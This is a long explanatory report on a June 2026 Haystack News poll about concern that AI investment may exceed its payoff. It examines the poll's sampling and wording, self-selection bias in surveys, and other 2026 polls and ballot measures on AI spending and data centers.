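# The June 2026 Haystack News poll on AI spending, and whether the spending will pay off

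## The poll and the trillion dollars it was about

In June 2026 Haystack News, an American service that streams news video, published a poll of more than 4,100 Americans about spending on artificial intelligence. Over half said they were "very concerned" that AI investments may far exceed their payoff, and about 14.5% were "somewhat concerned". Respondents also raised concerns about utility bills and emissions.

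Most of the investment goes into data centers, which are buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. The largest models need many thousands of specialized chips, along with equipment to power and cool them. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and their equipment in 2026 alone. Sales of AI products bring some of the money back. People disagree about whether sales will ever bring back enough, and the round figure used in that debate is $1 trillion.

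### Haystack News and its poll

Software engineers Daniel Barreto and Ish Harshawat founded the company as Haystack TV in 2013, after both found it hard to watch television news without cable. Haystack News describes its product as a free, personalized newscast. The software uses a viewer's location, interests and favorite publishers to build a playlist of short clips, which people watch on smart TVs, streaming devices and phones. The Streamable's *Haystack News Review* counts 400 local, national and international news providers on the service, including stations that ABC, CBS and Fox own. Advertising pays for the free version, and viewers can remove the commercials for $4.99.

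Haystack also runs polls inside its app. Its help page *What is the Newsline and How Do I Use It?* describes a scrollable bar that shows headlines, weather, quizzes and polls while a video plays. Viewers vote with the remote control or a tap, and the software chooses which polls to show them based on their interests. Whether the June poll ran on this bar is unknown. If it did, the respondents were an opt-in sample, meaning they chose to take part rather than being selected at random, which would limit how well they represent the country. If Haystack hired a survey firm to find respondents, the limits could be quite different.

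The two reported answers, "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned", account for at least about 65% of respondents. The rest, at most about 35%, could include people who were unworried, were unsure or had never thought about it. In a sample of 4,100, more than 2,050 people were very concerned and about 600 were somewhat concerned, a ratio of more than three to one. That ratio may reflect strong feeling in the public. It may also mean that people with strong feelings were the most likely to answer, or that the list of options led respondents to choose answers near the top of the scale.

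Much of what one would need to decide between these explanations is unknown:

- the exact wording of the question, and whether it mentioned $1 trillion;
- the other answer options, and the share of respondents who chose each;
- how Haystack recruited respondents, and whether one person could answer twice;
- the dates on which Haystack collected the answers;
- whether Haystack weighted the answers, that is, adjusted them so that groups such as the young or the old counted in proportion to their share of the population;
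- whether Haystack gave a margin of error, the range of chance variation expected in a random sample;
- how many respondents raised utility bills or emissions, and whether they did so in their own words or picked the items from a list.

The missing wording matters because being concerned that spending may far exceed its payoff is different from expecting that it will. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of a crash and someone who is certain of one could both answer "very concerned". The 65% therefore measures worry and doesn't show how many Americans expect a loss. YouGov and The Economist came closer to asking for a judgment in February, when 54% of Americans said that companies were investing too much in AI, according to Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI* (2026).

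The last item on the list also affects how to read the result. If hundreds of people typed in complaints about their electricity bills unprompted, the subject was already on their minds, but if Haystack offered "utility bills" and "emissions" as boxes to tick, the answers show only that respondents agreed when someone else raised it.

### What the trillion dollars counts

Most published totals for AI spending measure capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centers and power equipment. A company spreads this cost over the asset's useful life through a yearly charge called depreciation, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the year it pays. The totals generally exclude running costs, such as AI researchers' salaries and the electricity that runs the models.

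Published estimates of spending for 2026 are fairly close. At the end of March, The Star reported in *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, put capital expenditures at up to $700 billion. In May, Echo Group, a vendor that had run a short opinion survey on the subject, put big technology companies' 2026 capital expenditures on AI infrastructure at nearly $720 billion.

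The $70 billion gap between the two figures doesn't show that spending plans grew, because Angelo's higher figure came out on March 9, three weeks before the $650 billion one. Angelo's figure is probably the top of a range, since it was given as "up to" $720 billion. It may also cover more companies, which could explain some of the gap. Echo Group's survey asked about Meta, Amazon and Apple, and Apple is not among the four companies behind the $650 billion. It is safer to say that the largest technology companies planned to spend between $650 billion and $720 billion in 2026, with weaker evidence for the upper end.

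Company guidance would be a firmer basis. This is the capex forecast a company gives investors, usually with its quarterly results. But adding up guidance takes some care. Microsoft's financial year ends on June 30, so its annual figure covers different months from Amazon's. Amazon also builds warehouses, so a total that includes all of its capex will overstate AI spending.

None of the estimates for 2026 reaches $1 trillion. It is unknown which companies and years the trillion in the Haystack poll's subject covers, or whether it refers to money already spent, money planned or a forecast. There are two obvious ways to arrive at such a number.

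One way to reach $1 trillion is to count more than a single year. The four companies would spend that much in about 18 months at $650 billion a year, or about 17 months at $720 billion a year. Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, refers to "trillions of dollars in spending", and both figures can be right if his covers a longer period.

The other is to count more companies, such as Apple, the specialist firms that rent out AI chips, and the AI developers themselves. This makes it easy to count the same money twice. Suppose an AI developer agrees to pay a cloud company $50 billion for computing, and the cloud company spends $50 billion on a data center to supply it. Adding both commitments gives $100 billion for a single $50 billion data center.

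Four companies would spend $1 trillion in roughly a year and a half at the rate they planned for 2026. This comparison gives only a sense of scale.

When Haystack published its poll, half of 2026 remained, and the companies could in principle have cut any spending they had not yet committed to. Money already paid for chips is much harder to recover. A warning that spending may exceed its payoff can therefore affect only the money that companies have not yet spent.

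### Whose payoff

"Payoff" could mean two things in a question like Haystack's. The private payoff is the profit that investors and companies earn on AI spending. The social payoff is the gain to everyone, including users and workers, minus the costs that others bear.

The spending can lose money for investors and still benefit society, or the reverse, as two invented cases show. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers and earns back only $80 billion. Its customers get $60 billion of value beyond what they pay, and people living near the data centers bear $10 billion in costs from higher bills and dirtier air. The investors lose $20 billion, but society is $30 billion better off (−20 + 60 − 10). Now suppose the company earns back $130 billion, its customers gain $10 billion beyond what they pay, and other people bear $50 billion in costs. The investors gain $30 billion, but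 society is $10 billion worse off (30 + 10 − 50). Someone who told Haystack that the spending may exceed its payoff could have had either case in mind.

Professional investors mostly care about the private payoff, because their job is to judge whether shareholders will get their money back. In a February Bank of America survey, a record 35% of fund managers said that companies were spending too much on AI, according to Axios.

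Some evidence suggests that the wider public thinks more about the social payoff. In Echo Group's survey, 46% of respondents regarded Wall Street's scrutiny of AI spending as necessary oversight, and 33% thought it too early to judge the returns. Only 11% said that companies should focus more on profits than on AI hype. Asked which payoff they most wanted to see, 42.7% chose jobs and economic growth, and about 34% chose lower costs for consumers. One vendor's quick survey is weak evidence about a whole country, but the preference is plausible, because most people will judge AI largely by how it affects their work and expenses.

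Americans seem to expect few new jobs from AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on an index that Axios and the polling company CivicScience built from the answers of more than 7,300 American adults in October. Respondents expected AI to grow the economy but did not expect it to add jobs, and overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. If jobs are the return people most want, someone could believe that AI companies will prosper and still be very concerned about the payoff.

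Krugman, an economist, has a similar view of the public's dislike of AI. In his subtitle, he contrasts the trillions in spending with higher interest rates and "hardly any jobs". Higher rates count against the social payoff. When companies borrow heavily to build data centers, they compete with other borrowers for the same savings, which can make a mortgage or car loan more expensive even for people who own no technology shares.

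Utility bills and emissions, the two subjects that Haystack's respondents raised, are also mainly social costs. An AI company pays for its own electricity, which reduces its profit. But if its demand raises a neighboring household's rates, the household pays the increase, which does not appear in the company's accounts. The same is true of the harm from a power plant's emissions, unless a tax or regulation makes someone pay for it. So the respondents who raised these subjects were probably thinking about more than shareholders' returns.

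Private losses can also spread to the public. Alli Finn, who directs community partnerships at the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and campaigns against the spread of data centers, argues that a burst AI bubble would fall on "everyday people". In the institute's *Data centers are spreading so are moratoriums*, Finn warns of "stranded assets", which are assets that lose their use before anyone has recovered their cost. For example, a utility might build a power line for a data center that later closes. If the contract does not require the data center's owner to cover the remaining cost, the utility may try to recover it through the rates that other households and businesses pay. How much of a failed investment would reach the public depends on what each party agreed to pay for, which can differ between projects.

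## How far the result can stand for all Americans

Whether the worried majority in Haystack's poll reflects the country depends mainly on how Haystack, a media company, found its respondents, which is unknown. If it counted the answers of whoever chose to respond, the percentages describe only those people. The sample of more than 4,100 is several times the size of many national polls, but its size matters much less than how the respondents were found.

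### What 4,100 answers are worth in a random sample

The first reading would be right if Haystack had used a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. According to Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults*, most American panels of this kind recruit by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers at random and then interview people online. Random selection works because a person's opinion has no influence on whether the pollster picks them. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), also the source of the main formula below, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred, however large the pot.

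The margin of error puts a number on the chance variation that remains. For a percentage near 50, where the variation is greatest, it is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the range so that about 95 of every 100 random samples land within it. For 4,100 respondents the result is 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. For the 14.5% who were "somewhat concerned" it is smaller, about 1.1 points.

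With a true random sample, the combined 65% who were concerned would safely be a majority of the country. The "very concerned" group might not be, because "over half" could mean 51%, and with a margin of error of 1.5 points, the true figure could be as low as 49.5%.

Real surveys have wider margins than this formula gives, mostly because of weighting. If people under 30 are 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, the pollster can count each of them twice, which corrects the balance but makes the result depend more on fewer people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people about AI in June and July. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for a sample of that size, but the stated margin was 3.48 points because the survey's design increased the variance by a factor of 1.67. The same factor would widen Haystack's margin to about 2 points, which is still small.

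### Why size does not cure bias

All of this holds only when chance determines who answers. In an opt-in sample, people choose whether to answer, and their reasons may be related to their opinions. Meng derived an identity that shows how much error this can cause.

Give every adult two numbers. R is 1 for a person who answered the poll and 0 for everyone else. G is 1 for a person who holds the opinion in question, here being worried, and 0 for everyone else. The worried share among respondents equals the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by the average of R. The average of R is simply f, the share of the population that answered. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations then gives

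error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between answering and holding the opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is 0.5 when the population splits evenly.

In a hypothetical population of ten adults, five are worried. Four of the ten answer a poll, three of them worried and one not, so the poll shows 75% worried when the true figure is 50%. In the formula, f is 0.4 and the correlation is about 0.41, so the error is 0.41 × 1.22 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 points. The formula is exact for any poll, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are accurate.

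The United States has about 270 million adults, so f for a sample of 4,100 is about 0.000015, and the middle term of the formula is about 257. With a correlation of 0.001 and an evenly split population, the error is 257 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 13 points. A random sample of about 15 people would typically have an error that large.

Even a correlation of 0.001 between being worried and answering the poll matters in a sample this small. When only 4,100 of 270 million adults answer and half of all adults are worried, the correlation cannot rise above about 0.004, even if every respondent is worried. At 0.001, roughly 19 of every million worried adults answered, against 11 of every million others, so worried adults were about 1.7 times as likely to answer. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, under the same assumption that half of all adults are worried.

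| Correlation | How likely worried adults were to answer, compared with others | Error | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.05 times as likely | 1.3 points | about 1,500 people |
| 0.0005 | 1.3 times | 6.4 points | about 60 people |
| 0.001 | 1.7 times | 13 points | about 15 people |
| 0.002 | 3.1 times | 26 points | about 4 people |

Haystack's finding that 65% of respondents were concerned could reflect a true share of 50% if concerned adults had been about 1.9 times as likely to answer as everyone else. The "very concerned" majority is less secure. If very concerned people had been 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, a poll would show 50% when the true share was 40%. These differences in response rates are large, but not implausible for a poll that people can ignore.

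The poll could also understate the country's concern. If Haystack ran it in its app, the software that matches polls to viewers' interests may have shown it mostly to people who follow technology or business news. Those people may be more enthusiastic about AI than most Americans, though they may also have seen more stories about an AI bubble.

Haystack could not find out from its own data how its respondents differ from people who did not answer. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about this, because everyone in it has answered. Haystack would need an outside figure for comparison.

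### Large polls that went wrong

Elections sometimes supply that figure. From a large survey of voters in 2016, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. (The value can't be carried over to Haystack's poll, where it would exceed the maximum.)

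*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 its estimate was 17 points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses in each round, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its 95% ranges contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave internet access to members who lacked it.

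In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. One reason was that its weights left out education. Adults with no more than a high school education are 39% of the population but were 21% of the Facebook sample even after weighting, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and it drew its households at random from those with an email address or telephone number on file, but its estimate was still far off. Drawing a sample at random does not guarantee that the people who answer are representative, and weighting corrects only for differences that the pollster has measured.

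In India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents estimated vaccination less accurately than a designed survey with 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, accepts that big surveys don't solve every problem but objects to judging them by Meng's correlation alone. The measure leaves out errors unrelated to who is in the sample, and it does not show whether a survey can track trends. A poll that is always 10 points too high can still show that opinion is rising. This is a fair defense of surveys that ask the same question every week, although Bradley and colleagues found that the errors in the two large surveys they studied grew over time. It does little to defend a single poll whose main result is the level of opinion at one time.

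The best-known failure of a large poll came before the presidential election of 1936. The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, mailed out about 10 million postcard ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. Of those, 54% were for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41% for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 61% of the vote. The formula for random samples would have given the poll a margin of error of about 0.06 points, but its figure for Roosevelt was 20 points too low. In its final report, *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, the magazine told readers that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". The history site History Matters reprints the report.

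The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll was wrong mainly because most of Roosevelt's supporters who received a ballot did not return it, according to *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012). The evidence is a May 1937 Gallup poll that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came largely from telephone directories and car registrations and so favored richer people, but owners of telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt. This matters for Haystack because a question that reaches a fair cross-section of the public can still produce a lopsided result if one side is keener to answer.

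The *Digest* had also picked the winner in every presidential election from 1916 to 1932, which gave its editors confidence in the method. But Chance, Kerr and Palmer show in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* that its 1928 poll overstated the Republican share in every state. The Republican won easily that year, so the poll still picked the right winner.

### When weighting works

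The *Digest*'s ballots recorded how people had voted in 1932. Weighting the 1936 answers by those earlier votes would have put Roosevelt ahead in the electoral college, although the estimates would still have overstated Landon's support. A self-selected sample can therefore still be useful, but how well a pollster can correct it depends on having information closely tied to the opinion being measured.

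Modern opt-in panels recruit many volunteers, usually online, and rely on this kind of adjustment. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults from three probability-based panels and three opt-in providers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* explains that each sample had a target of 5,000 people to keep chance variation small. The average error of the opt-in samples was about twice that of the probability-based samples.

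The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, has reached a similar but more qualified view. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes two AAPOR task forces. The first concluded in 2010 that samples without random selection are generally less accurate. The second found in 2013 that such samples had often done well in election polling, but that the evidence in other fields was less clear. It also noted that the methods had changed a good deal.

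Bias is easier to detect and correct in election polls than in polls about AI spending. A person's last vote is a good guide to the next one, so weighting by past votes removes much of the bias, and pollsters can soon check their estimates against the election result. Age, education and party may each be related to worry about an AI bubble, but probably none of them predicts it nearly as well as a past vote predicts a future one, and there is no official count of worried Americans to check the poll against.

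Still, national estimates from opt-in samples often come close to the known figures. Dutwin (2025) acknowledges this, though he has little reason to favor such samples because he runs AmeriSpeak, a panel at the research organization NORC that recruits by random sampling. He finds the estimates less stable for smaller groups and notes particular criticism of how opt-in samples represent Hispanic respondents and adults under 30. If Haystack used a good opt-in panel, its national figure would deserve more trust than any breakdown by age or ethnicity.

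YouGov's March poll for UMass Lowell (2026) is an example of careful adjustment. YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and matched them to a model of the adult population by gender, age, race and education, which left 1,000. It then weighted those 1,000 to the same model. The stated margin of error was 4.05 points, compared with 3.1 points from the simple formula for 1,000 people.

Researchers disagree about whether such a margin means anything. Gallup notes that the traditional calculation requires a known probability of selection, which people in opt-in panels do not have. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at AAPOR's 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer cited the association's own earlier statement that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". The objection seems right for a margin calculated directly from the traditional formula. A margin from a model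 can be informative, but only to the extent that the model has removed the bias, and the margin does not show whether it has.

An unadjusted poll inside a news app would be weaker than any of these panels. People generally join a survey panel before they know what a particular survey will ask. A viewer who sees a question about AI spending already knows the subject when deciding whether to vote, so interest in it can directly affect who takes part. Pew's finding that opt-in errors are about double would then probably understate Haystack's error.

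### What "concerned" and "payoff" might have meant

Meng's identity covers error from who answers a poll, and it assumes that the answers mean what they appear to mean. Question wording is a separate source of error that even a perfect random sample would not remove.

If Haystack's question used the reported phrase, that AI investments "may far exceed their payoff", it mentioned a possible shortfall but not the possibility that the spending might earn back far more than it cost. Respondents who had never thought about the finances of data centers would learn from the question that a large shortfall was possible, and perhaps that informed people were worried about it. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, particularly on subjects where they have no settled view. This tendency could affect answers to a question about concern even if it didn't use the word "agree",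 because respondents who say they are concerned accept its premise.

People can also be concerned about AI without being mostly negative about it. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited about it, so at least 15% were both. When Pew asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other, 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% chose the middle answer (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). These two reasonable ways of asking about concern gave results 28 points apart, though the surveys differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

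Roser compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them, though the size of the negative share depended on the question. Something similar could be true of AI spending, which would make the direction of Haystack's result more trustworthy than its percentages. But the five surveys asked about AI in general, and people who dislike AI may still expect it to make money.

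The split between strong and mild concern in Haystack's poll also looks unusual. Far more respondents were "very concerned" than "somewhat concerned", whereas in Quinnipiac's poll 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. It would be a little surprising if Americans felt more strongly about the returns on AI investment than about AI itself, which makes it more likely that the sample or the wording produced some of the difference.

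Some respondents could have taken "payoff" to mean profits for investors, and others benefits to society as a whole. Weighting cannot separate the two groups.

Haystack could have measured much of the wording effect by splitting its respondents at random into two halves. It would ask one half the question as reported, and the other half whether the payoff will be larger than the investment, smaller, or about the same, with a "don't know" option. Because the split is random, any large difference between the halves must come from the question. This works even in an opt-in sample, although the size of the effect might differ in the wider public.

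### What Haystack would need to disclose

Most of this uncertainty comes from missing information that pollsters have standard rules for disclosing. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) asks them to report how many people they interviewed from each source. For a probability sample, they must give the sampling error and discuss whether it allows for weighting. For any other sample, they may give a measure of precision only if they define it and describe the underlying model in detail, including how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise, they must state that they did not select the sample by a probability method.

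News organizations can be stricter. Before reporting a poll, ABC News requires a detailed account of the method, the full questionnaire, the complete results and, in nearly all cases, a probability-based sample. Many news organizations don't apply such standards. In *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026), the committee of the European Survey Research Association warned that cheap online surveys were getting more coverage without enough scrutiny of their methods.

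The most useful thing Haystack could disclose about its poll is how respondents came to see the question. If a survey firm drew them at random from a list covering nearly all households, the national figure would have a margin of error of about 2 points, plus any error from people who declined to answer. If they came from an opt-in panel, readers would also need to know how the results were weighted, especially whether the weights included education, party and use of AI. Even with those weights, an error of several points would be unsurprising. If they were viewers who tapped an answer on the screen, the percentages would describe only those viewers, and there would be no sound way to calculate a national margin of error.

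The next thing to check would be the full questionnaire, including the order of the questions and every answer option. An earlier question about rising electricity bills, for instance, could have worried respondents before they reached the one about investment. Publishing the share who chose each answer would also show whether the remaining 35% or so were mostly unconcerned or mostly unsure. If most were unsure, the poll would contain little evidence of people who expect the spending to pay off.

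## What other surveys and votes of 2026 show

Wilkins (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble*, reports part of that breakdown. Of Haystack's respondents, 55% were "very concerned" about a bubble and 9.4% were "not very concerned". Adding the 14.5% who were "somewhat concerned" brings the concerned share to about 70%. About 21% gave some other answer. Wilkins also links to a poll page on Haystack's website, so Haystack probably polled its viewers rather than hiring a survey firm. This is a good reason to check the result against surveys with better-known samples.

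### Whether companies are spending too much

Pollsters often asked Americans about AI in 2026, but rarely about AI spending. A February 13–16 survey for The Economist by the polling company YouGov (2026) came closest to Haystack's subject. In that survey, 54% of Americans said companies were investing too much in AI, 22% said the right amount, and 4% said too little. About 20% gave no opinion.

YouGov asked a similar question on April 1–5. In *AI Usage* (2026), 48% said that American companies were investing too much, 24% about the right amount and 3% too little, while 25% were not sure. The 1,082 respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel, and YouGov weighted the results by factors including education, party and past votes. It put the margin of error at 3.9 points, so chance could explain most of the six-point fall since February. In both months, about two-thirds of the people with an opinion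 said "too much".

These results support the direction of Haystack's finding, since hardly anyone wants companies to spend more, but they make the level of concern it reported harder to believe. If fewer than half of Americans thought in April that companies were overspending at all, it would be odd for 55% to be very concerned in June that the spending won't pay off. Opinion could have changed in between. Technology shares lost nearly $1 trillion in market value on June 23, two days before Wilkins' article, although Haystack may have collected its answers before then.

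The answer "too much" also covers objections unrelated to returns. In the February survey, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 45% expected it to have a negative effect on the economy, while 16% expected a positive one. Someone could call the investment excessive because they expect AI to succeed and destroy jobs.

Echo Group's survey does little to settle the matter. According to *AI Spending on Trial* (2026), it had 82 respondents, so the 46% who called Wall Street's scrutiny necessary were 38 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and Echo Group does not explain how it found its respondents. Respondents preferred jobs to lower consumer prices by 35 to 28, a gap that chance could easily produce.

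Bloomberg Law's *Companies Overpaying for AI Add to Bubble Risks* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of 149 people who follow financial markets thought the returns did not justify what companies were spending on AI. Bloomberg surveyed them between September 29 and October 8, 2025. More than two-thirds of the same respondents expected AI to keep lifting corporate results, so many must have thought both that AI helps companies and that companies are overpaying for it. The sample is small and does not represent the general public.

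### Views of AI in general

In Pew Research Center's surveys, the largest rise in concern about AI came well before companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. For *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. The survey ran on June 22–28, the week of Wilkins' article, and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

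Adults under 30 are an exception to this stability. Their concern has kept rising, while most of the increase among older people came in the first two years (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Other pollsters found that opinions of AI had worsened over the past year. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of adults said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 randomly chosen adults by telephone on March 19–23, and the margin of error was 3.3 points. The share expecting more harm than good was nearly the same, at 53%, in a September poll that Quinnipiac published under the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

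*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, found that 39% of respondents think AI does more harm than good, a much smaller share than in Quinnipiac's poll. The figure was up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% of 2023. Another 9% said AI does more good than harm. The main reason for the difference between the polls is probably that Gallup let respondents say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose a side or decline to answer.

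Americans view AI more favorably when asked about its effect on their own lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October ABC News/Washington Post poll of Ipsos' randomly recruited panel. In that poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but respondents split evenly on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Haystack asked about the whole industry, so its question probably drew more pessimistic answers than a personal one would have.

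Most adults also think AI is developing too quickly. Labow (2026) puts the share at 64%, with 8% saying development is too slow. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 using NORC's AmeriSpeak panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too quickly". The gap between the parties was smaller around the time of Haystack's poll, when YouGov (2026) found on May 29–June 1 that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two surveys used different samples and wording, so it is unclear whether the parties have moved apart.

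According to Krugman, 28% of respondents to a Wall Street Journal poll from September wanted AI to move full speed ahead, and everyone else wanted it slowed or stopped, at least for a time.

Such widespread unease about AI could have raised Haystack's figures even among respondents who knew nothing about the industry's finances.

### Data centers, bills and the environment

Electricity prices worry more people than almost any other consequence of the building boom. In a June poll of 4,531 people by Reuters and Ipsos, 77% said they worried that AI would raise electricity prices, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, also ran a poll with AP-NORC. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) reports that 84% were at least somewhat concerned about the effect of data centers on electricity prices, including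 63% who were very concerned.

Many people worry about their bills whatever the cause. Issues & Insights' *Americans Fear Higher Costs, Strains On Electricity Grid, From Data Centers* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,463 voters from July 28 to August 1. Asked whether they were concerned that their household's bills would increase over the next 12 months, 41% were very concerned and 34% somewhat concerned. The total, 75%, is close to Reuters' 77%, although this question did not mention AI or data centers. A poll about AI's effect on bills may therefore measure people's existing worry about bills more than their knowledge of data centers. The same could be true of the Haystack respondents who raised the subject.

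In the same EPIC poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned about the environmental impact of AI, up from 41% a year earlier. The increase is too large to be chance, because the earlier figure came from 3,154 adults, drawn from NORC's random panel and an opt-in sample, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). Among young adults, the share rose from 38% to 60%. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, attribute much of the overall increase to Democrats. Worry about emissions thus divides the parties more than worry about bills does, though these questions cover all environmental harm, including water use.

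Survey results differ most on whether people would accept a data center near their home. The last column in the table below is what remains after subtracting support and opposition. The first row comes from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), and the second from a Politico poll that appears in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026).

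| Source | Date | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | December 2025 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Draeger | published February 2026 | 37% | 28% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | 24% | 65% | 11% |
| Reuters | June 2026 | 14% | 57% | 29% |

Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opinion probably became more negative during the year. Pew's surveys showed such a change between January and September, although many people remained unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*).

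But the change can't explain everything in the table, because opposition more than doubled between February and March and then fell in June. Some of the difference must come from the surveys themselves. Quinnipiac's interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer, which pushes undecided people to take a side. SurveyMonkey (2026) included a neutral option in a survey of 18,853 people from an opt-in panel, and 47% opposed building AI infrastructure, 27% supported it and 26% were neutral.

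Support also depends on what people think a data center would cost them. In the Politico poll, support for a local data center fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to electricity bills, and to 12% at $50. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of people who opposed a local data center gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac read these reasons from a list that did not include poor returns for investors.

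### The ballot measures of November 3

Local measures to restrict data center construction were on the ballot in 10 states on November 3, and CNBC counted 41 of them. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

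A vote is better evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because it has consequences. A town that turns away a data center gives up the tax revenue and construction work it would have brought, while a survey respondent can oppose a project without giving up anything. The votes also show that, at least in these places, the opposition found in the polls was strong enough for people to act on it.

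The surveys, which have mostly found opposition between 57% and 70% since March, are a better guide to national opinion than these votes. The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot where a project is already controversial, and towns that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote. Counting measures also gives a small town the same weight as a large county. The 40 to 1 result therefore does not mean that 98% of Americans, or even of the voters in those towns, oppose data centers.

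The votes are even weaker evidence of whether AI investment will pay off. Someone who owned technology shares and expected them to rise sharply could still have voted against a noisy building on their street. The restrictions could affect investors' returns by delaying projects or moving them to more expensive sites, but people didn't need a view about that to vote for them.

### Rising use and favorable views

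Americans have been using AI more while growing more negative about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, about half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 51% had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier.

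These figures make it unlikely that the concern comes mainly from people who have never tried the technology. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Rising use is also some evidence that the data centers will not stand idle. It is weaker evidence that they will earn back their cost, because people can use many AI tools for free.

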